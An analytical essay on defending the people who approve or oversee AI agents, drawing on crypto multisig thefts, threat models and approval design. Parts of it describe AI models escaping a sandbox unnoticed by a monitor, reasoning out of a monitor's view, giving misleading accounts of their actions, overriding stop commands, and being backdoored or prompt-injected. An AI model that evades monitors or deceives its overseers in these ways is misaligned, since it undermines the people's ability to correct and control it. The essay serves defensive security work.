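Researchers can study years of thefts from people who sign cryptocurrency transactions, and a handful of experiments on people who approve an agent's commands. For people who oversee AI systems in hospitals, public agencies or AI companies, they mostly have expert analysis of what attackers could do. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, built a threat model by going through a system part by part from an attacker's point of view and listing possible attacks. They didn't observe any attacks or estimate how often each would succeed or what it would cost, although they advise organisations to assess how easy and how damaging attacks on their own systems would be.

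### Who can intervene on whom

In the diagram that the threat model is based on, the overseer is directly linked to the users, the AI system, the decision-support software, management and an outside advisory board, while the AI system is linked only to the users and the overseer. An attacker can therefore approach the overseer through almost any of the other people or systems shown.

A trust boundary is a line where one side has more rights than the other. Usually these are rights to read data or run programs, but Ditz and colleagues include the right to intervene. They draw five boundaries. One separates the users from the AI system, and the other four separate the overseer from the users, the AI system, management and the advisory board. Management has the most rights, followed by the overseer, the AI system and the users. The board has no rights in the system, although its guidelines influence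 what the overseer does.

The diagram by Ditz and colleagues has no boundary between the overseer and the decision-support software. The altered page at Bybit is a good reason to add one, because an overseer whose dashboard comes from a supplier depends on that supplier's developers, as Bybit's signers did. Ditz and colleagues list the software among the parts exposed to tampering, but both of the tampering attacks they describe in detail are on the AI system. Their diagram is deliberately abstract, so an organisation could add the missing boundary to its own version.

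### Six classes of threat

Ditz and colleagues looked for threats using STRIDE, a checklist named for the initials of its six classes of attack. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced it at Microsoft in 1999. Much of the table below draws on Ditz and colleagues' example of an eye clinic, where an AI system examines retina scans and suggests diagnoses and treatments to a doctor.

| Class | What the attacker does | Example |
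|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under somebody else's identity | A fake message from the clinic's IT support obtains a doctor's remote login |
| Tampering | Changes data or a system's behaviour | A patient wears contact lenses that look normal but mislead the AI model |
| Repudiation | Does something forbidden that the records can't prove | A bribed overseer carries out a forbidden operation and alters the log |
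| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | A visitor alone in the consulting room copies patient records |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unusable | Ransomware disables the clinic's network, and the scanner keeps working without effective oversight |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains more rights than the system's owners intended | An intruder infects the scanner and uses it to reach files that it normally can't read |

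The doctor in this example is both a user of the AI system and its overseer. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same overlap among people who use AI agents. These users want the agent to finish a task, but they also have to decide when to stop it.

The checklist comes from software security and fits deceived approvers rather poorly. Ditz and colleagues treat social engineering mainly as a way to steal an overseer's login. At Bybit and Drift, however, the signers kept control of their keys and approved the wrong transactions themselves. An altered display counts as tampering, but an attacker who wins an approver's trust over several months may not need to alter any data.

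### One attack on each condition of oversight

Ditz and colleagues also treat the four conditions of effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others, as things to protect. All four must hold at once, so oversight resembles Varian's weakest-link game.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the AI system and about what an intervention would do. An attacker could undermine it by secretly corrupting the model's training data so that the model misbehaves only in particular circumstances. An overseer who had only seen the model behave normally would then misunderstand it. The signers at Bybit were honest, free to refuse and able to stop the transfer, but they lacked epistemic access.

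An overseer with causal power can change what the AI system does. If an attacker gives the system the same privileges as its overseer, the system may be able to override a command to stop. In that case, the overseer would see the problem but could do nothing about it.

Self-control means that the overseer's actions are the overseer's own. A blackmailer could take it away by threatening to harm the overseer's family if the overseer reports a warning. Tiredness can also weaken self-control, even without an attacker.

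The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer is trying to do the job properly. The most direct attack is to get an accomplice hired as an overseer. Poor working conditions can have a similar but milder effect, because badly treated staff may stop caring whether they catch anything.

### Attacks on what people understand

Dykstra (2026), a researcher at BBN Technologies, part of the defence company RTX, gives more attention to threats against people who consent to the wrong thing. In *Accountable partial understanding*, he argues that attackers can exploit the gap between what an AI agent does and what any responsible person understands about it. He sorts such attacks by whether they target the agent's instructions, the evidence about its actions, its authority or its supervisors' understanding.

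One of his examples is a security operator who supervises an agent that can block network traffic and revoke logins. Suppose the operator has told the agent to reduce the number of alerts. An intruder who sets off frequent, minor-looking alerts may benefit when the agent suppresses them, because the operator then sees a shorter list and a fluent summary, and has less reason to look further. If the intruder also acts when the operator is already overloaded, the operator may not read even a fairly good summary.

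Dykstra argues that an attacker who controls what people see and when they see it may get the desired result "without directly defeating a single technical control". If he is right, hardening the code wouldn't close this route, because the software is working as designed. He blames the design of these systems rather than careless staff, and writes that oversight becomes "an accountability ritual" when people have to approve actions without the information they need.

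This is also expert analysis, and Dykstra reports no incidents or experiments of his own. Experiments on approvers support some parts of it, such as fatigue after many prompts and confidence in faulty work, but they don't show how often an attacker could combine these weaknesses against a trained operator.

### Outsiders, insiders and the AI system itself

The outsiders Ditz and colleagues consider are criminals who want a ransom and foreign governments that attack a country's infrastructure. These attackers can choose to target either a program or a person, as in the route-choice model.

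Insiders already have access, so better code doesn't force them to change their methods in the same way. Better code may affect how much outsiders will pay them, since better physical security at the port of Rotterdam seems to have made employees there more useful to traffickers. Unlike other insiders, managers can tell an overseer to ignore something. Ditz and colleagues list management among the parts exposed to spoofing, but a real manager can give an improper instruction without a false identity.

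The AI system under oversight may itself become an adversary if its goals differ from its developers' or an attacker has taken control of it. It would already be inside the organisation and might supply much of the information its overseers use to judge it.

### The thin record of real cases

There are public reports from 2025 and 2026 of attempts to reach people who work on AI, but most of them look like espionage.

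In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign against American specialists in AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, reports that the hackers seemed to be linked to China and impersonated several well-known people. One pretext was an invitation to join an AI policy advisory committee, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the group wanted the experts' logins.

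Those logins would not have given the hackers control of an AI system. The hackers were trying to learn about American strategy and regulation, according to *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026). In the diagram by Ditz and colleagues, these experts most closely match the advisory board, which has influence but no rights.

AI companies expect attackers to target their staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. The cases that prompted these precautions include a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian whom prosecutors charged with stalking staff at the software company Palantir.

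In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have already targeted the company. It also warns that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The false applicants are the nearest thing in these reports to the attack on fitting intentions, because one could end up in a job that involves oversight. But Anthropic doesn't say that any of them wanted such a job, and a company listing its shares has a legal incentive to mention every risk.

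None of these reports describes an attack on someone because that person approves or monitors an AI system's actions. Such attacks may be rare, or companies may not have noticed or disclosed them. The early stages would also look like ordinary spying. The Binance attackers first learned about one engineer's job and colleagues, and a spy might similarly learn which employees review an AI system's alerts, even if nobody ever acts on that information.

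### Are the automated safeguards getting harder to attack?

AI safeguards can push attackers toward people only if the safeguards are improving. The evidence on whether they are differs between ordinary software, the protections inside AI models and the monitors that check what models do.

Formal verification of ordinary software has advanced a great deal. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in them that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, which made them impractical for most projects.

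According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs starting from 239 particular points exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory. They apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of one type of computer. A library that meets this standard can still send money to the wrong person if it is programmed to do so.

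Formal proofs also need human review. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, explains that a proof can't guarantee that the formal statement means what was intended. A person has to check that it does, which for a full cryptographic protocol can involve a thousand lines of formal definitions. Succinct found this much easier than checking every step of the argument by hand. But an attacker who can't break a proof could still try to get a reviewer to accept the wrong statement, much as Tornado Cash's voters accepted a proposal with an extra function.

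Most software falls far short of this standard. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI, Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview identified an estimated 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as serious, which suggests a total of nearly 3,900. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that the projects' maintainers can't keep up because finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Until they catch up, an attacker with a capable model may find software easier to attack than before.

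CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026 with the help of a commercially available Anthropic model. The break-in makes it hard to argue that hardened systems have left attackers with no choice but to target staff.

The protections inside AI models have improved, but from a low level. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how long its experts took to find a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found some weakness in every system it tested.

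A 40-fold increase sounds decisive, but it may not change an attacker's choice. If the work took ten minutes before and an expert costs $200 an hour, the cost rises from about $33 to about $1,330. In the treasury example, deceiving people cost $1 million. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, bypassing the model would still be the cheaper route. (AISI's figures are a year old, and newer protections may take longer to defeat.)

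### Monitors and the people who read their alerts

The evidence suggests that monitors are not hardening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is often another AI model, which can block an action or refer it to a person.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could get worse. By December the institute had test results, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

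Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down, but models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models that AISI tested was about six minutes.

AISI also told models to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused the task in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in every environment, about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one would have ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a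 pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The results suggest that monitoring is getting harder, but they don't measure how often monitors fail in normal use.

This changes how much an attacker has to deal with people. In the treasury, a harmful transaction has to get past the signers whatever else happens. With a monitor that refers suspicious actions to a reviewer, a harmful action succeeds if the monitor misses it, or if the monitor catches it and the reviewer wrongly clears it. If the monitor misses a share m of harmful actions and the reviewer clears a share h of those referred, the chance of success is

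m + (1 − m) × h

Suppose the reviewer wrongly clears 40%, about the rate at which Yan's participants approved overreach when they reviewed every action. For 100 harmful attempts, made-up rates for the monitor give these results:

| Monitor misses | Succeed unseen by the reviewer | Succeed because the reviewer clears them | Total | Share through the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 70 | 29% |
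| 20% | 20 | 32 | 52 | 62% |
| 5% | 5 | 38 | 43 | 88% |

As the monitor improves, the number of harmful actions that succeed through the reviewer nearly doubles, although the total falls. An incident count would look like partial displacement even if the attackers' behavior stayed the same, because the reviewer now sees attempts that used to go unnoticed.

Read from the bottom up, the table shows that as models become harder to monitor, more harm gets through but less of it involves the reviewer. An attacker therefore has less reason to spend months deceiving that reviewer. Organisations may respond by sending more actions to people for approval. That would give attackers more approvers to target, but the cause would be a weaker automated safeguard rather than a hardened one.

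### Why the blockchain record may apply to AI oversight

The strongest similarity is that a few people have the final say and depend on information that others prepare. An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a small team reviews the ones that a monitor selects. The team sees alerts, summaries and a dashboard. Mitchell and colleagues complain that agents present their processing "on their own terms" instead of starting from what the person needs to know.

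Adding reviewers may provide little extra protection if they all read the same misleading summary, just as Bybit's signers all relied on one altered page.

The thefts also suggest that attackers will target people other than the approvers. In the Ronin, KelpDAO and Binance cases, they deceived engineers and then misused machines that could sign. In AI oversight, the equivalents of those engineers are the people who maintain the monitors, set their thresholds or manage the reviewers' accounts. Attackers could exploit them even if an AI company trained its reviewers perfectly.

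Some of the methods used against blockchain projects carry over to AI companies almost unchanged. North Korean groups have posed as employers to reach developers, while Anthropic reports applicants who pose as somebody else to get jobs. Both exploit hiring, which requires a company and a stranger to trust each other on limited evidence. Governments also have reasons to attack AI companies, and they can pay for long campaigns that produce nothing for months.

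### Where the comparison breaks down

A thief who empties a treasury gets money within seconds, but someone who deceives an AI overseer usually gets only a wrong decision. That decision may be worth a great deal to a hostile government but very little to a criminal, so V, the value of the prize in the route-choice formula, depends much more on who is attacking than it does in a treasury theft.

How far the blockchain record applies also depends on what the AI system does, and it is a better guide to overseeing payment agents than to most other kinds of AI oversight. If an agent pays invoices, the person who approves the payments guards money, so the comparison with a crypto signer is close. At the eye clinic, an attacker might want patient records or a ransom, and could get either without persuading a doctor to accept a diagnosis. A spy who wants an AI company's technical secrets may prefer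 to target an engineer with access to them rather than anyone who reviews alerts.

Crypto theft is also unusually hard to reverse, though some of the money stolen from Binance was frozen. A company can often restore deleted files, cancel an order or shut down a misbehaving AI system, but it can't recall secrets that have reached a competitor or undo a patient's treatment.

Repeated attempts favoured attackers who targeted signers, but time can help an overseer, who may get several chances to notice a harmful process. Suppose the process runs for five hours and the overseer checks it every hour, with a 60% chance of noticing the problem each time. If the checks are independent, the chance of missing it all five times is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. This advantage disappears if the dashboard is wrong, because the overseer will then see the same false information five times.

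An overseer's decision is also less clear-cut than a signer's. At Bybit, the transaction had a definite effect, which a signer could in principle have worked out on another computer. An overseer may have to decide whether an agent's plan is too risky or its explanation is honest, and experts could disagree even with all the facts. The attacker might not need a convincing lie, since a little doubt can be enough to stop somebody from shutting down an expensive system. But an overseer can ask questions, run further tests or restrict the system while investigating, whereas a signer can often only approve or refuse.

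An overseer's evidence may also come from the system being overseen. Unlike a smart contract, an AI agent explains its own actions, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or concealed failures. This can mislead an overseer even without an outside attacker. Getting independent evidence about an AI system is therefore probably harder than it was in the thefts, where the signers' wallets had no part in deciding what to request.

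Dykstra gives a reason to expect fewer attackers to move from machines to people with AI than in crypto. A contract follows fixed rules, so an attacker can't get an exception through persuasion. An AI agent interprets language, and anybody who can influence the documents it reads may be able to influence what it does. Dykstra thinks this is easier than manipulating a colleague, and organisations have less experience preventing it. If so, an attacker facing both an agent and its approver might deceive the agent, whose explanation might then persuade the approver.

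Finally, attackers and researchers both know much less about AI oversight than about blockchains. Attackers usually can't look up even how many people review an AI company's alerts, so displacement may take longer than it would in crypto. Researchers have no ledger that would show a failure of oversight. Binance's report of 57 attempts it stopped was incomplete, but no AI company mentioned in these reports has published even that much about attempts on its reviewers or on the engineers who maintain its monitors.

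## Designing human approval that withstands attack

Organisations have to decide how to protect their approvers before anyone knows how often attackers will target them. They can at least start from past failures: signers who saw a false transaction, unwatched votes, uncancelled permissions and unread prompts. Most remedies come from people who studied a single incident or who sell the remedy, and researchers have tested very few of them against attackers.

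### A display that the requester doesn't control

At Bybit, every signer read the transaction on a page that the attackers had altered. The direct remedy is a second display, from another supplier, that reads the transaction itself and ignores the requester's description. Better versions also simulate the transaction by running it on a copy of the blockchain, then list the resulting changes in balances, owners and permissions. A signer who saw that the transaction would replace the program governing the wallet would be unlikely to mistake it for a routine transfer.

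*Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) recommends both measures for multisigs on the Solana blockchain. Choudhury works for Range, which sells both. OpenZeppelin, which offers security reviews, thinks proper verification could have prevented the Bybit theft. That is plausible, because the transaction had one definite effect and the signers would have recognised it as wrong. The experimental support is weaker. When researchers redesigned a display for finding an AI agent's errors, people became faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. A truthful display helps people who would refuse if they knew the facts much more than it helps people who aren't paying attention.

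The second display adds a fee and some minutes to each approval, and work stops whenever the two displays disagree, even when the reason is innocent. Simulation shows only what a transaction would do now. Tornado Cash's voters approved a program that its author could replace after the vote, and simulating the original program would not have revealed the replacement.

For an AI agent that pays invoices, the approval screen should take the payee and amount from the software that will make the payment, not from the agent's summary. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that reviewers also see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, because the action alone doesn't give them enough to judge. But a fluent explanation can also lead a reviewer to a bad decision. It would be safer to show the exact action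 first, with the explanation beside it, labelled as the agent's own.

The system that carries a reviewer's approval needs protection too. In one arrangement that AWS describes, reviewers use an approval application that holds the credentials and passes on their decisions. An attacker who controls the application could report approvals that nobody gave, so it needs as much protection as a signing service. The payment software should also accept an approval only for the exact request that the reviewer saw.

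### What extra approvers buy

A multisig should survive the loss of some of its signers. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of five signers, and success with one doesn't affect the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule the attacker needs three, four or five of them:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

Under a 2-of-5 rule like Drift's, the same calculation gives 8.1%. Now suppose all five signers read one display, and the attacker has a 5% chance of falsifying it well enough to deceive everyone. The attack succeeds if the display is false or, in the other 95% of cases, if the attacker compromises three signers separately:

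5% + 95% × 0.86% ≈ 5.8%

| Rule | Signers fail independently | With a shared display that deceives everyone 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 5.3% |

Requiring a fourth signature makes the attack almost twenty times less likely to succeed if there is no shared display. With a shared display, the fourth signature only lowers the attack's chance of success from 5.8% to 5.0%, because nearly all of that chance comes from the display.

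Making the display harder to falsify, or adding an independent one, reduces risk more than adding signers does. If the attacker's chance of falsifying the display falls from 5% to 2.5%, the risk of a fraudulent 3-of-5 approval drops to 3.3%. If that chance stays at 5% but the signers always compare the display with a second one, which the attacker has a separate 5% chance of falsifying, the risk drops to 1.1%.

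Independence is easy to get wrong, though. If three signers use one display, the other two use another, and nobody compares the two displays, the risk rises to 7.1%, which is higher than with one shared display. The attacker can still get three signatures by falsifying the first display, and can now also start by falsifying the second, which yields two.

These probabilities are made up, and real signers share more than a screen. They may work for the same company, trust the same outsiders and use the same laptops. Requiring more signatures also makes it harder to act on legitimate requests. If each signer is unreachable on 10% of days, a 3-of-5 multisig can't act on 0.86% of days, a 4-of-5 on 8.1%, and a 5-of-5 on 41%.

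### Delays, cancellation and expiry

A timelock gives defenders a second chance after the approvers have failed. If a 3-of-5 multisig with a shared display approves a malicious action in 5.8% of attacks, and a team watching the queue cancels four out of five of those actions, then 1.2% of attacks succeed. The team needs a source of information other than the display that misled the signers, or it may cancel nothing.

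Someone also has to notice the action before it does any damage. Bybit's chief executive heard about the theft half an hour after signing because the ether was gone. With a timelock, the ether would still have been there, so somebody would have had to spot the pending transaction and recognise what it was. Trail of Bits blames the Beanstalk theft on a one-day delay that nobody monitored. But the founders had seen the proposals and thought them odd, so monitoring isn't enough unless the people doing it can work out what a proposal does and know when to cancel it.

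Drift had a timelock until five days before its theft. According to Choudhury, the timelock typically delayed administrative actions by 24 to 72 hours, but on 27 March Drift's security council changed a member and moved to a new multisig with no delay. On 1 April the attackers emptied the main vaults in about 12 minutes. Any change that shortens or removes a delay should therefore have to wait out the existing delay.

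The best field evidence for cancellation comes from governance votes. Pahari and colleagues studied ten attempts, a small sample, and found that a trusted person's power to refuse stopped five of them.

Delay is a minor problem for a contract upgrade that customers can wait for, but a serious one for almost anything they want today. On a public blockchain, delay can also help attackers, because everyone can see a repair waiting in the queue and attackers can use it to find the flaw before the repair takes effect.

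Approvals should also expire. At Drift they didn't, and at least two signers had signed by 23 March, nine days before the theft. The change of multisig on 27 March seems to have interrupted the attackers' access, but they had restored it by 30 March. Expiry would probably have had a similar effect by forcing the attackers to deceive the signers again and risk discovery, though they had already deceived them twice.

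Solana's usual limit of about 90 seconds is too short for signers in different time zones or for keys kept offline, and Choudhury notes that offline signing and scheduled payments are legitimate reasons for longer-lasting approvals. A multisig could instead give signers a day to collect their signatures and then discard the request. If a timelock follows, the action should lapse unless somebody executes it soon after the delay ends. Signers should also be able to see every open approval, since two people may each have forgotten one.

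Expiry works poorly if attackers can collect approvals in bulk. Binance's service signed fifty authorisations. Donnelly explains that each was valid for only one position in the wallet's sequence of transactions, but the attackers needed only one to match. A service needs to limit how many unusual approvals it issues, as well as put an expiry date on each.

### Limits on what one approval can release

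Trail of Bits' *Safer cold storage on Ethereum* (2025) describes multisigs as "all-or-nothing" security models because nothing else protects the money once an attacker has enough signatures. It proposes using a wallet whose code enforces limits that the signers can't waive on the spot.

Limiting how much one approval can release reduces what an attacker can steal, which extra signatures don't do. In the treasury example, deceiving the signers was profitable only above $25 million. If one approval can release at most $10 million before the defenders would notice, the $100 million treasury is worth no more to this attacker than the $10 million one, and the attack loses $0.6 million on average. The limit therefore gives the attacker a reason to give up, not just to switch methods as better code did. If deception cost a tenth as much and worked as often, the limit would have to be below $2.5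 million to make the attack unprofitable.

Drift had withdrawal limits, but the attackers raised them twentyfold with the same stolen authority they used for everything else, which made the limits ineffective. Raising a limit therefore has to require more signatures and a longer wait than spending within it.

The decisive approvals at Bybit and Binance moved no money, so limits on payments would not have stopped them. Useful limits also have to cover changes to ownership, permissions and code. For most wallets, a sensible limit on such changes is zero on an ordinary day.

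Limits force customers with large, urgent and legitimate payments to wait or split them. The case for limits rests on the arithmetic and these thefts, and no study compares losses at wallets with and without limits.

### Separate powers and the four levels

Trail of Bits combines several of these measures in a scheme with four levels of maturity. Its example is an imaginary lending project whose administrators can choose which assets customers may borrow, set interest rates and price sources, collect fees, and pause or upgrade the contracts.

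At Level 1, a single key controls all of this. A project that uses the key often, or might need it quickly, probably has to keep it on a computer connected to the internet. At Level 2, where Bybit was, a multisig replaces the key. A thief now has to compromise several people, but can then do just as much damage, and without delay. Changing a fee takes the same authority as replacing the whole program.

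Level 3 adds timelocks and divides the powers among at least four roles:

| Role | What it can do | Signatures | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core system | Upgrade the contracts | Many | Long |
| Operations | Change everyday settings | A medium number | Medium |
| Pause guardian | Stop the project in an emergency | Few | None |
| Cancel guardian | Cancel an approved action during its delay | Few, or a single key | None |

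Someone who deceives the operations signers can change settings after a wait, but can't replace the contracts. The core signers act so rarely that any request to them stands out, and they have time to examine it. A thief who gains only the power to pause can interrupt the service but do nothing more.

Separating roles takes more people, wallets and rules, and each can introduce a mistake. Trail of Bits also expects pausing to become less useful, because attackers increasingly send transactions through private channels where defenders can't see them in advance. Compound, one of Trail of Bits' examples of Level 3, lost a vote to a group of token buyers in 2024. Separate roles limit what an attacker can do with a stolen role, but they don't protect against someone who wins the vote that directs those roles.

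Level 4 removes the administrative powers. Nobody can upgrade the contracts, so there is no upgrade key to steal. To add a feature, the developers publish a new version and customers move their money to it themselves. The exchange Uniswap and the lending project Liquity come close to this, though a few small powers remain. Nobody can intervene in an emergency or repair a bug, so the code has to be simple and extremely well tested. An exchange that holds its customers' money can't work this way, because someone has to be able to send it to them.

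The scheme is a good checklist, but Trail of Bits supports it by reasoning about designs rather than by comparing losses at each level.

### Practising revocation

The Ronin thieves used a permission that should have ended months earlier, and Binance needed nearly four hours to cancel one that its service had just issued. Every standing permission should therefore have an entry in a register, with its scope, its end date, and the names of people who know how to cancel it. Keeping the register takes little staff time. Practising cancellation takes more, and a drill on a live system can go wrong, so a company might practise first on a wallet holding a few dollars.

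A drill would probably have shown Binance's staff how hard it is to cancel an authorisation. Replacing the wallet's keys doesn't cancel one, according to Donnelly. Staff could hardly have prepared a cancellation in advance either, because Ethereum accepts an authorisation only if it matches the wallet's current transaction count, and this wallet's nonstop payments kept changing that count.

Even perfectly drilled staff can be too slow to stop a theft. The attackers took $2.53 billion less than four minutes after Ethereum accepted the authorisation, so staff who needed ten minutes to cancel it would have been too late to save that money. They might have saved some of the $823 million that left afterwards. Binance is now reviewing how it responds to incidents.

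A reviewer who approves a whole kind of action once gives an AI agent standing permission to repeat it. AWS recommends tying each permission to a specific command or resource, recording it and making it revocable. The riskiest actions shouldn't qualify for standing permission, or somebody should have to reconfirm it at regular intervals. Permission to pay one supplier up to $500 a month is a manageable risk, but permission to make any payment removes the approver from payments altogether.

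### Fewer and weightier prompts

In an hour a day, an approver can review 180 requests at 20 seconds each or 12 at five minutes each. Even a careful approver can't check 180 properly in that time, so somebody has to decide which 12 the approver should see.

AWS suggests letting an agent read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for minor changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should determine the level of approval, based on the kind of action and circumstances such as its time, source and frequency. A language model shouldn't make this decision, because if it reads the same documents as the agent, the same hidden instructions could cause it to label a dangerous request as minor. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to another reviewer or fail. BonkDAO's members lost their treasury under a system in which a lack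 of response helped the attacker.

Evidence on whether fewer prompts help is mixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests that a high volume of prompts does harm. But in Yan's experiment, the ten-prompt group blocked slightly less overreach than the eighteen-prompt group. Reducing the number of prompts may help only if the remaining ones also look different and get more time.

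Sorting actions by whether they need human approval creates a new target, since an attacker can try to make a harmful action look minor or split it into pieces that each look harmless. That is a reason to count recent actions as well as judge each one separately. Sorting also lets most actions go ahead without human approval, so the fixed rules have to be good enough to handle those actions alone.

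Organisations could measure their approvers' attention by occasionally planting a harmful-looking request that does nothing if approved. These tests might also improve attention, because programmers in one experiment caught more silent mistakes right after a visible failure. But that improvement seemed to fade quickly, and reviewers who expect tests may start treating a real attack as another test.

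### Coercion, bribery and recruitment

Training in spotting suspicious emails would have done little to protect the people at Drift. Choudhury reports that the attackers' intermediaries met them in person at several conferences, discussed trading in detail and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. According to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), North Korean groups often approach several of a company's system administrators, developers and treasury staff at once, with job offers tailored to each. Some of those approached will usually be interested enough to reply.

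A company can reduce the damage by giving signers a device they use only for signing and an isolated machine for running strangers' code. Neither is very expensive. Making people comfortable reporting a suspicious interview is harder, because they have to admit they were looking for another job. Promising not to punish them is free, and a single report can warn colleagues whom the same recruiter has contacted.

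Ditz and colleagues recommend practice attacks and role play for people who oversee AI, a procedure and a secure channel for reporting threats, and rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. They say researchers still have to evaluate how well such measures work for human oversight.

The design of the system may protect approvers better than training does. Someone who can't release money alone, or can't release it immediately, is less useful to a kidnapper or briber. For example, Binance's Withdraw Protection lets customers block withdrawals from their accounts for one to seven days, and a stricter mode can't be cancelled, according to CMC Crypto News' *Binance Launches Withdrawal Lock To Counter Wrench Attacks*. Customers give up access during that time, even if prices collapse. The lock deters only attackers who know about it and believe it is real, and one who learns of it too late may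 still hurt the victim.

Engineers need protection as much as approvers do. OpenZeppelin suggests that reviewers ask what would happen if someone hacked the laptop of a developer who deploys contracts. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance loosened some staff permissions during this year's push to use AI and is now restricting employees to the information their jobs require. It has also invited three outside companies to audit its security. The looser permissions were presumably convenient, and losing that convenience is the main drawback of tightening them.

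### Easy to stop, hard to extend

The roles at Level 3 follow a principle that applies well to AI. Actions that reduce a system's power should be quick and need few people, while actions that increase it should be slow and need several. For the agent that pays invoices, a company with five authorised people might set rules like these:

| Change | Approvals needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent or remove one of its permissions | Any 1 | None |
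| Restart it with the same powers | 2 | None |
| Raise its payment limit for one task, after which the increase lapses | 2 | A few hours |
| Give it access to a new account or tool | 3, from different teams | Two days |
| Switch off its monitor or change these rules | 4 | A week |

The monitor is in the last row because disabling a safeguard extends the agent's power, even though it looks like switching something off. Removing Drift's timelock was such a change. The stop also has to work on something outside the agent's control, such as the company's credentials at the bank, because an AI system could gain enough privileges to override its overseers, a kind of attack that Ditz and colleagues consider.

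Stopping an agent should require fewer people than granting it a new permission, because a stop is more urgent. Suppose each of the five people independently has a 50% chance of being reachable within five minutes. If any one of them can stop the agent, there is a 3% chance that nobody will be reachable to do it. If two have to agree, the chance that too few are reachable is 19%, and if three have to agree, it is 50%. A five-minute delay hardly matters for a new permission, so the company can wait until enough people are available.

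Making the agent easy to stop invites sabotage. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of the five people, there is a 41% chance that the attacker could make at least one of them halt the agent for no good reason. A competitor might want that, as might an intruder who hopes staff will tire of false alarms and stop using the button. For the invoice agent, a false stop means an afternoon of late payments. The rule is sensible as long as a false stop does much less harm than a missed one, which is usually true of payments but much less certain for an AI system that helps run a hospital or a power grid.

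Several additions make the stop button less useful for sabotage. A stop can lapse after an hour unless a second person confirms it, and the records can identify who used the button. Someone who has stopped the system twice without good reason can lose the right to do so alone. Where stopping is dangerous, the button should switch to a safe manual procedure. At the eye clinic in Ditz and colleagues' example, doctors could go back to examining the scans themselves. None of these measures helps if several insiders work together, but such a group could do more harm in other ways.

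The opposite objection is that an emergency may leave no time for a delay. Often, though, the emergency calls for a stop, which isn't subject to the delay. If attackers are exploiting a contract, its owners can pause it at once and spend the next two days approving the repair. The pause keeps customers from reaching their money, but it also keeps thieves from taking it. Emergency powers that go further than a pause are risky, as the Beanstalk and Drift thefts showed.

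In a few emergencies, an AI system needs additional permissions immediately. For example, a system that defends a network may need access to another department's machines while an intruder is moving through them. The company can approve that access in advance, for named machines and a few hours at a time. But it can't foresee every emergency, and some attacks will succeed because permission came too late. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how often such emergencies happen compared with attempts to fake one.

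### Should people approve routine actions at all?

A rival view is that the best way to protect approvers is to have fewer of them. The experiments are a good argument for this, since Anthropic's testers stopped hardly any of the dangerous commands that its automated check had missed. An attacker can still deceive, threaten or bribe an approver who adds so little. Exchanges also have a practical reason to use fewer approvers, since customers expect immediate withdrawals.

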